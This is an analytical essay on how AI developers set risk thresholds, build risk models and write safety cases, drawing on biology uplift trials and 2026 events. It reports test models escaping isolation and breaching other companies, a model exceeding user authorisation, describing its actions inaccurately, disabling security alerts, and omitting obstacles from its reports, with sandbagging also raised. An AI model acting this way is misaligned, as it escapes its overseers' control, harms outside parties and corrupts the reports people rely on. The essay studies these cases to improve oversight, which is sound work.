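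A pass on Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer supports a strong argument either way, a situation the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, whereas the quick tests mostly measure the model's knowledge.

In February 2026, the same month as that admission, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a large trial of what novices can do. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, where they worked without a teacher or a written procedure on tasks that together model making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

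Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). That result alone could mislead an operator into concluding that the models gave no uplift, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

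Other measurements suggested that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

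That range matters for GovAI's estimate of bioterrorism risk, which started from a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of undergraduates who could make a pathogen. In this trial, such a rise would have taken completion from 6.6% to 16.6%, or 2.5 times as high. The trial does not quite exclude this, because the interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62. The pooled analysis narrowly excludes it, with an upper limit of 2.35 for the same three tasks. The trial tasks were also easier in some respects than actually making a pathogen, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

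Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between high test scores and modest practical help. Written tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to someone who cannot recognise a wrong answer, in which case the danger would be smaller than the scores imply. Or the participants may have used the models badly, and more practised users could get much more help. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

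A risk model built before the trial would have used a forecast in place of the result. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The figure for the AI group was five times too high. Earlier experts had expected models to take longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test. OpenAI's o3, which had already done so, was among the models that participants could use. A risk model based on these forecasts would have underestimated what the models knew and overestimated what novices would achieve with them.

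A risk model is more useful after the trial. In the earlier invented example, a thousand people a year try to make a pathogen and one succeeds without AI. If the pooled range applied to them, there would be between 0.7 and 2.6 successes a year with AI. This range shows how uncertain AI's effect remains after the trial, though it is not enough to decide whether to add safeguards. The model would also include obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory as separate factors, making it clear that the trial did not test the whole path to harm.

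Newer evidence has not settled the question, partly because the models have changed. Hong and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 included an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). If a model could do the whole workflow, a novice's clumsiness would matter much less. But the test used a simulated laboratory, which leaves out the physical difficulties that stopped most people in the trial.

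### Harm before the decision

Developers often apply their criteria at release, because they lose much of their control over a model afterwards. But in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. Anthropic also revealed that Claude had breached three companies during testing, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

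OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the company first rated a model Critical for hacking in September. Its thresholds therefore did not require safeguards during the July tests, even though the models were capable enough to break into another company.

Removing a model's guardrails and giving it tools makes a capability evaluation more accurate, but it also makes an escape more dangerous, so the testing is itself part of the hazard. A company therefore has to decide how securely to run such a test before it knows the result.

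The same gap exists in ordinary work inside a company. Transformer describes two harms that would not require a release. An insider could misuse a version of a model without guardrails, or a model that writes research code could sabotage the experiments its developers use to judge safety.

A risk model could easily have missed this accident too. SaferAI's formula starts from the number of attackers. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face, so that number and the estimated harm would both be zero. An event tree could include the accident if it began with a model entering a test and branched wherever the isolation, the monitoring or the staff's response could fail. Drawing that tree would not have taken much imagination, since Transformer calls an internal model going rogue one of the biggest fears of many people who work with AI.

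A risk diagram would still have required OpenAI to estimate a probability for each branch. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The same people would probably have put the chance of an escape too low. But the diagram would have had a branch for monitoring, and someone filling it in would have had to notice that there was no monitoring. This seems more useful than the probability estimate, because it doesn't depend on getting the number right.

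OpenAI responded mostly with simple rules that apply earlier. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Staff are also expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The pause rule has a clear cut-off, specifies an action, and concerns something staff can observe while they still have time to intervene.

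The new rules did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

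### When conduct matters more than ability

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also exceeded what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

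Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a model that was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits. A capability threshold could not have identified this problem. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking and released it with safeguards, so a finding that GPT-6.1 Astra was also highly capable would not have been a reason to treat it differently.

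The two kinds of performance can conflict. OpenAI wants to reduce "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task, but a persistent agent may also bypass an obstacle that someone put there deliberately. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. A model can get this wrong even without being deceptive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as covering security notifications and disabled them.

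A company could apply a simple criterion to conduct directly, for instance by refusing to release any model that exceeds its authority in more than one in 10,000 test tasks. But OpenAI has not published a cut-off that explains its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. Outsiders can see that both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had problems with honest reporting, but not how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was or why OpenAI considered GPT-6.2 Astra acceptable to release.

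A risk model would handle conduct better than a capability threshold does, because it can include ability and behaviour as separate factors. Suppose that users give a model 10 million tasks a month, that it exceeds its authority in one task in 10,000, and that one such action in 1,000 does serious damage. Then

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 1 serious incident a month.

A new model may exceed its authority twice as often as the old one and, because it is more capable, be three times as likely to do serious damage when it does. If the old model caused one serious incident a month, the new one would cause six. Evaluators would miss the doubling if they tested only the model's ability, and the tripling if they tested only its conduct.

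The rate at which a model exceeds its authority has to come from tests, which OpenAI acknowledges are also proxies. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants to see, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests may be good enough for the comparison OpenAI cited, between GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor, but less reliable as an input to the calculation above. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, whereas a model that waited for one rare opportunity to cause serious harm might exceed its authority only once.

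### The same score in different surroundings

The danger from a model can change after evaluators have measured its ability, even if the model and its score stay the same. Suppose 100 criminal groups use a model with a given hacking score, each makes 20 attempts a year, and 5% of the attempts succeed. There will be 100 successful attacks a year. If the price of access falls and 300 groups use the model, there will be 300. If companies then repair their software and the success rate drops to 1%, there will be 60.

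Access to models with dangerous capabilities can change quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI limited its most capable hacking model to approved security teams because it considered a general release too risky. Two weeks later it put models with comparable abilities on open sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. The article advises banks to assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. The versions on sale have guardrails, so an attacker won't necessarily get everything from the model that an evaluator can.

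Defenders also change the risk. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used the restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has started to release fixes. The model's skill at finding flaws therefore makes up-to-date browsers safer. An organisation that doesn't update its old software gets no such benefit and may face attackers with better tools.

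Tests also go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to be able to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, but took longer and cost more. A criterion that recorded only whether a model could break in would give both models the same result. The difference in cost could matter a lot to an attacker with a fixed budget, who can pay for twice as many attempts if the price halves.

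A probabilistic model has its clearest advantage here, because its inputs include the number of attackers and the strength of the defences, which an analyst can change without testing the AI system again. But someone has to update them, and collecting the data takes time. After the AI Security Institute's result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to regard any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, SaferAI's estimates, published in December 2025, are already out of date. SaferAI also holds the victims' defences fixed, so its published figures would not reflect the repairs to Firefox.

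The cut-off in a capability threshold can go out of date in the same way, and the problem is harder to notice. A developer may have set the cut-off at 60% because few criminals could afford the model and most companies could repair their software in time. Unless the developer recorded those assumptions, an operator two years later would see only the 60%.

### What neither method includes

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, distinguishes four conditions by what people know about possible outcomes and about their probabilities. He uses "risk" more narrowly than usual, and the examples in the table are not his.

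| Condition | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known and agreed | Well founded | How often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts |
| Uncertainty | Known and agreed | No firm basis | Whether AI helps a novice to make a pathogen |
| Ambiguity | Disputed, or described in conflicting ways | May be well founded | How far an agent should go before it asks permission |
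| Ignorance | Not all known | No firm basis | A danger that nobody has thought of |

Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" is mostly uncertainty in Stirling's sense, because people agree that a novice with a pathogen would be a disaster but cannot say how much more likely AI makes it. It also includes some ambiguity in his sense, because people disagree about how much help counts as "significant". A better trial would reduce the uncertainty, but the people who set the threshold would still have to decide how much help is significant. The balance between perseverance and obedience in GPT-6.1 Astra involves a similar choice, since two evaluators might agree on how often the model carried on without asking and still disagree about how often it should have.

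Probabilistic risk assessment works best under what Stirling calls risk, and it can represent some uncertainty with wide ranges. It is less suited to ambiguity, because the analyst has to pick one definition of harm before calculating anything, and readers may not notice that this choice settled a disputed question. Under ignorance, the analyst cannot include the hazard at all.

Nuclear analysts have a related term, completeness uncertainty, for doubt about whether a risk model includes every important path to harm. A path may be missing because analysts deliberately left it out, perhaps to save time, or because nobody knew about it. Suppose a risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.05% to 0.2%, but omits a path with a chance of 1%. The true total is about 1.1%, more than five times the top of the range. Drawing a million more samples from the model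 would not correct the range, because the samples vary only the factors the analyst included.

An analyst could try to allow for this. If there were a 20% chance that such a path existed, it would add

0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

to the expected risk, which is twice the estimate for everything in the model. The doubt about completeness would then matter more than all the detailed work. But nobody has data from which to derive the 20%, and an analyst who wanted a lower total could easily choose 2%.

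A company can set thresholds only for the hazards it tracks, so its thresholds are incomplete. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An ability whose danger is severe but not yet measurable would therefore not be tracked. OpenAI put several such abilities, including sandbagging and bypassing safeguards, in a separate group for research. In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework that also covers loss of control, so the range of hazards it covers is now somewhat wider.

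Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, identifies two further omissions in Anthropic's original scaling policy. The policy assessed each model separately, so an attacker could get dangerous help by combining several models that were each below the threshold. It also defined a catastrophe as damage that a model causes directly, which left out indirect contributions such as an arms race between countries that speeds up the use of AI in cyber warfare. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against using simulation as the only safeguard because its results might not carry over to the real world.

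Both examples would be hard to turn into a score, and a risk model would need a lot of guesswork to cover them. But people who build a risk model have to write down the paths to harm, which can reveal one that the existing rules neglect. The WASH-1400 analysts did this for small leaks and human errors four years before Three Mile Island. AI companies could do much more of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company could make such a list without estimating any probabilities.

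### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

One reply is that an operator should not wait until a hazard is well understood before guarding against it. Under the precautionary principle, when there is reason to suspect that an action could cause severe harm and no scientific consensus that it is safe, those who want to take it must show that it is safe. Kasirzadeh thinks developers should seriously consider applying this principle to the most capable models until better evaluations exist. They would set lower thresholds, test for longer and release models in stages. As a simple criterion, the principle is to apply safeguards when danger "cannot be ruled out".

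Anthropic's precautionary use of its ASL-3 safeguards from May 2025 is a favourable case for precaution, since the company says the burden on its operations was reasonable. The later laboratory trial was consistent with both no effect and a large one, so if the company had waited for that evidence, it would still have had no answer nine months later. But Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking other developers and governments to act. A competitor can reply that Anthropic adopted the safeguards out of caution, which does not prove anything about the danger.

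OpenAI's precaution was more disruptive. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal activity that did not meet stricter security controls. It also stopped some training of other models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, although the break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for these measures. Help Net Security reports substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research. Even safety researchers, whose work OpenAI prioritized, had to wait for secure environments. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

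Because of the precaution, OpenAI had stricter controls in place for 25 days before it concluded, on September 1, that Astra had reached the Critical level. The precaution was not a false alarm by OpenAI's own definition, but one correct result does not show how often the rule will be right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, the original test missed 10 dangerous models and wrongly flagged 180 harmless ones. If a more cautious cut-off raised the sensitivity to 98% and lowered the specificity to 30%, the test would miss only 2 dangerous models but flag 630 harmless ones. That is 450 more false alarms for 8 fewer misses, or about 56 for each miss avoided. The change is worthwhile if a missed dangerous model does, on average, more than 56 times as much damage as a needless set of safeguards. This condition is easy to meet when the safeguard is a filter that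 occasionally frustrates a biologist, but for a pause of several months, the answer depends much more on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a catastrophe.

More false alarms also make each alarm less informative. With the original test, 33% of flagged models are dangerous. With the cautious cut-off, 13% are (98 out of 728). If the operator can never rule out danger, the test flags every model and 10% of flagged models are dangerous, which is what the operator believed before running the test.

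OpenAI's labels are already becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are all rated Critical for hacking, and both GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biology. Of the three abilities that OpenAI tracks, only AI self-improvement separates the two GPT-6.2 models, with Astra at High and Sol below it. The shared labels may well be correct, but they don't account for OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-6 Cyber to approved users and then sell GPT-6.2 openly two weeks later. That decision depended on the safeguards and the terms of access, which need separate assessment.

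A rule that assumes a danger unless it can be ruled out also depends on who makes that judgment. thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models have reached the Critical level for biology but is not confident that they haven't, and would be more worried if they were not already Critical for hacking. Scores had dropped slightly on the tests for the High level and risen slightly on those for the Critical level, and thezvi could not rule out sandbagging. Someone with those doubts who applied the rule strictly would treat the models as Critical in biology, whereas OpenAI rated them High. A company can still decide how much doubt is enough, even though the rule sounds stricter than an ordinary threshold.

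This kind of precaution also works only against dangers that somebody already suspects. OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July, so a rule to act on known doubts would not have helped. Layered isolation, monitoring of all work that involves tools and a quick way to stop a model depend less on a correct list of hazards, and they can limit the damage from behaviour that nobody predicted. They can also fail, as the isolation did in July and September, but an operator can test them without knowing what the model will try to do.

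## Using risk models to set thresholds, margins and safety arguments

Isolation and monitoring can limit the damage from a danger that nobody has identified. For a danger that experts have identified, such as a novice making a pathogen, a developer can also calculate how much uplift from an AI system is too much. In the scheme that Koessler and colleagues recommend, a regulator or the developer first sets a limit on harm. Analysts then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which an AI system would exceed that limit, and the developer tests only for that ability.

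### From a limit on harm to a limit on uplift

Developers have published little reasoning of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. It found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it set its capability thresholds, and that Anthropic admitted being unsure how to choose one.

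GovAI's biological model has most of what such a derivation needs, although its author, Luca Righetti, used it in the opposite direction, to estimate risk from an ability. His central estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is that 10 points of uplift for science graduates making a virus, together with help in planning the attack, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimate of his 11 reviewers is the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% used earlier.

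Suppose that a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points a year. Using the reviewers' figures, and assuming that risk rises in proportion to uplift, each point of uplift adds

0.5 / 10 = 0.05 percentage points of yearly risk,

so the threshold is

0.1 / 0.05 = 2 points of uplift.

An AI system would cross the threshold if it enabled two more graduates in every hundred to make the virus. Righetti's own estimate gives a steeper slope, 0.085, and a lower threshold, about 1.2 percentage points.

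The limit of 0.1 points is invented, and setting a real one would be a political choice. The invented limit allows one extra epidemic every 1,000 years on average. Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so this amounts to 2,500 expected deaths a year, which many people would consider far too many. A regulator who accepted only a tenth as many expected deaths would need a threshold of 0.2 points.

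The assumption of proportionality also matters. In Righetti's scenario, the share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%, and the rate at which they try doubles. Risk from this group depends on the product of the two, so it becomes 11 × 2 = 22 times as high, an increase of 21 times the original risk. The limit allows a fifth of the full increase, or 4.2 times the original risk, which would make the total 5.2 times as high. There are two simple ways to get there:

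- If attempts grow in step with uplift, the threshold is 3 points, because (1 + 3) × 1.3 = 5.2.
- If help with planning doubles the attempts before there is any laboratory uplift, the threshold is 1.6 points, because (1 + 1.6) × 2 = 5.2.

An operator who tested only laboratory skills could not tell which of these applied. Righetti's scenario therefore requires both that a randomised trial finds the 10-point uplift and that a panel of experts judges the attack plans people make with AI to be "satisfactory".

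Developers can use the same arithmetic to work out how strong safeguards have to be. If a model gives 10 points of uplift without safeguards, classifiers that remove 80% of it leave 2 points, which is just within the limit. Koessler and colleagues want developers to design thresholds and safeguards together in this way to keep the estimated risk acceptable.

A threshold with a written derivation is also easier to update. If screening of DNA orders starts blocking half of all attempts, the slope halves and the threshold rises to 4 points. If instead three times as many people try, the threshold falls to about 0.7 points. GovAI has put the risk model online so anyone can change its inputs.

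Koessler and colleagues say that a risk estimate should inform a capability threshold, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design such as redundancy, but should not determine it. A company could keep a threshold that the estimate suggests is too loose, because the ability is very beneficial or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives the company a lot of discretion. Analysts have less incentive to produce low estimates than when one model's release depends on the answer, but they still have some, because they can see that a lower estimate gives the company a looser threshold.

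Many industries use two risk limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). If the limits were 0.1 and 0.01 points of yearly risk, a developer would have to consider protections once uplift reached 0.2 points and could not go ahead with more than 2 points. Critics say the principle is vague and can make companies too cautious. It would suit AI in one respect, because a developer could add inexpensive filters early and keep the most disruptive measures for higher levels of uplift. But it would require someone to be able to detect an uplift of 0.2 points.

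### What a safety margin costs

A safety margin is the distance between the point that triggers action and the point where harm becomes unacceptable. A margin is needed here mainly because nobody knows the slope. If the slope could be five times higher or lower than the estimate, the true threshold lies somewhere between 0.4 and 10 points. A factor of five may even understate the uncertainty. The reviewers' median estimate of yearly risk with AI's help was 0.6%, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 3.3%, and Righetti's own range was wider.

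A cautious operator would act at 0.4 points, a margin of 1.6 points below the best estimate. If the estimate is right, the operator would impose safeguards on models that add a fifth of the risk the regulator would accept. If the slope is five times lower, these models add only a twenty-fifth of that acceptable risk.

A larger problem is that nobody could run the test. The number of people that an uplift study needs in each of its two groups is roughly

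7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share who succeed without AI and p₂ the share who succeed with it. The 7.84 comes from two common choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the study's power). For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

| Uplift to detect | Success rate without and with AI | People in each group |
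|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 5% and 5.4% | 48,000 |
| 1 point | 5% and 6% | 8,100 |
| 2 points | 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 10 points | 5% and 15% | 140 |

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had 153 participants. Detecting an uplift of 2 points would take about 29 times as many people, and detecting 0.4 points would take more than 600 times as many. A safety margin can therefore lower the trigger to an uplift too small for any practical study to detect.

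Even the study with 2,200 people in each group would miss a real uplift of 2 points one time in five. A developer may need a much larger study to show that its model is below the threshold. If the true uplift is 1 point, ruling out an uplift of 2 points takes about 8,100 people in each group.

A study can use fewer participants if it measures a step that more people complete. In the laboratory trial, far more people succeeded at growing cells than finished all the core tasks. A study with about 200 people in each group could detect a difference in cell-growing success as large as the trial's, which was 13.5 points. Analysts would still need the risk model to estimate how much that improvement raises the chance of producing a finished virus.

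Another way is to estimate the slope more precisely. If analysts could narrow its uncertainty from a factor of five to a factor of two, the cautious trigger would rise from 0.4 points to 1, and the study would need 8,100 people in each group instead of 48,000. Research into how often people attempt such attacks, and why they fail, could therefore save more money than it costs. This is a good practical reason to build a risk model even if nobody trusts its total.

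The margin must also cover progress between tests. If each new model adds half a point of uplift and the safeguards take one model generation to build, the developer has to start building them when uplift is still half a point below the threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve this purpose, as did the fixed margin that Anthropic dropped in 2024.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Few developers could afford a trial with thousands of participants for every model. A common solution is to screen every model with quick tests and assess in depth only those that the tests flag. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does this for biological and chemical risks. It describes uplift studies as the most direct measurement, but uses automated benchmarks to set preliminary risk levels and show when a fuller evaluation is needed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier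 AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, also starts with low-cost evaluations. It has a threshold for general capability, then "pre-hazard" thresholds, and finally thresholds for the hazardous abilities themselves.

The two stages need different cut-offs. In the invented example of 1,000 models, the original test caught 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and the more cautious version caught 98. If a deep assessment catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines, the results are:

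| Quick test | Deep assessments needed | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 270 | 81 |
| Cautious cut-off | 728 | 88 |

A dangerous model that passes the quick first-stage test never reaches the second stage, so the quick test should be very sensitive even though it will raise many false alarms. Here the cautious cut-off catches about seven more dangerous models but requires 458 more assessments, or around 64 for each extra dangerous model caught. That might be worthwhile if an assessment takes a week, but not if it requires 4,400 volunteers.

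Screening saves the most effort on weaker models. A frontier model will probably fail any sensitive screen, as Anthropic's models did once they became too capable for its quick biology tests, and every new release then needs the deep assessment. The developer also has to decide how to treat a flagged model until that assessment is finished. If it carries on as normal by default, the screen only identifies which models need assessment. The developer can instead apply safeguards until the assessment clears the model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, which allows a quick decision and gives the deep assessment as much time as it needs.

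OpenAI has proposed a version of this for the whole industry. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives the correct continuation an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10.

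Developers can calculate perplexity easily, without anyone having to agree on which dangerous tasks to test, but it is a much less direct measure of potential harm than a biology test. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An operator should be able to apply a measure without its designer's help, which is currently possible with training compute but not with perplexity.

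### Arguments in place of a number

After a screen flags a model, the developer has to persuade somebody that it is safe to continue. The developer could compare a risk estimate with a limit or write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable, but the developer can support its claim with test results, design features and operating records without converting them all into one probability.

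A typical safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is examining four such claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while employees were using them;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

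Laying out the claims like this shows how they depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a model could have hidden its intentions in tests and in daily use, so the evidence for the second and third would be much weaker. That is a good reason for a reviewer to start with the fourth claim.

Arguments in words can also hide how doubts accumulate. If a conclusion requires four independent claims to be true, and a reader is 90% sure of each, the reader should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴). Each claim looks solid by itself, so a reader who doesn't multiply the probabilities could easily be too confident. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to obtain companies' risk estimates and the reasoning behind them, in which case the argument would include the numbers.

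OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after its models escaped. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. The company calls that "an aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

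The guidelines cover this kind of training but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Many of the recommendations are simple rules. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit later. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and pause the run before harm occurs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The safety case explains why a particular set of simple criteria is enough, and the staff on duty still have short rules to follow.

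By November 18, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. The company's safety argument changes as a model moves from training to use. During training, when staff know least about how a model will behave, they rely mostly on isolation and monitoring, and they give frontier models no live internet access. Once employees or customers are using the model, its good behaviour and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

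Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a looser standard. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold make a "strong argument" for safety. At the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This is a risk threshold, since it concerns the increase in the likelihood of severe harm, but it is stated in words, so "significantly" could mean 0.01 or 0.5 percentage points a year.

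The policy also describes how the argument should change as models improve. For sabotage by an AI system, the argument can at first be simple and rest mostly on what the system cannot do. Later it will probably need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the system's tendency to deceive. When AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

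Anthropic recommends the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it, although it expects to do so continuously for known weapons. It asks for arguments because it cannot yet specify the necessary tests and protections in advance, but it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Who can check the argument, and how fast

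Judging a safety case takes experts, confidential information and time. OpenAI's guidelines give the first check to senior managers. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the case, and this would count in their performance reviews. The individual vetoes are a strength, since one sceptic could stop a run. But all these people work for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety.

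Anthropic's policy says that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for this kind of outside review. At the first, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An outside auditor today can therefore judge whether an argument follows from the company's evidence, but cannot be sure that the company has shown all the evidence that matters.

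On November 16, OpenAI signed new agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in an attempt to give outside assessors deeper access. Their assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

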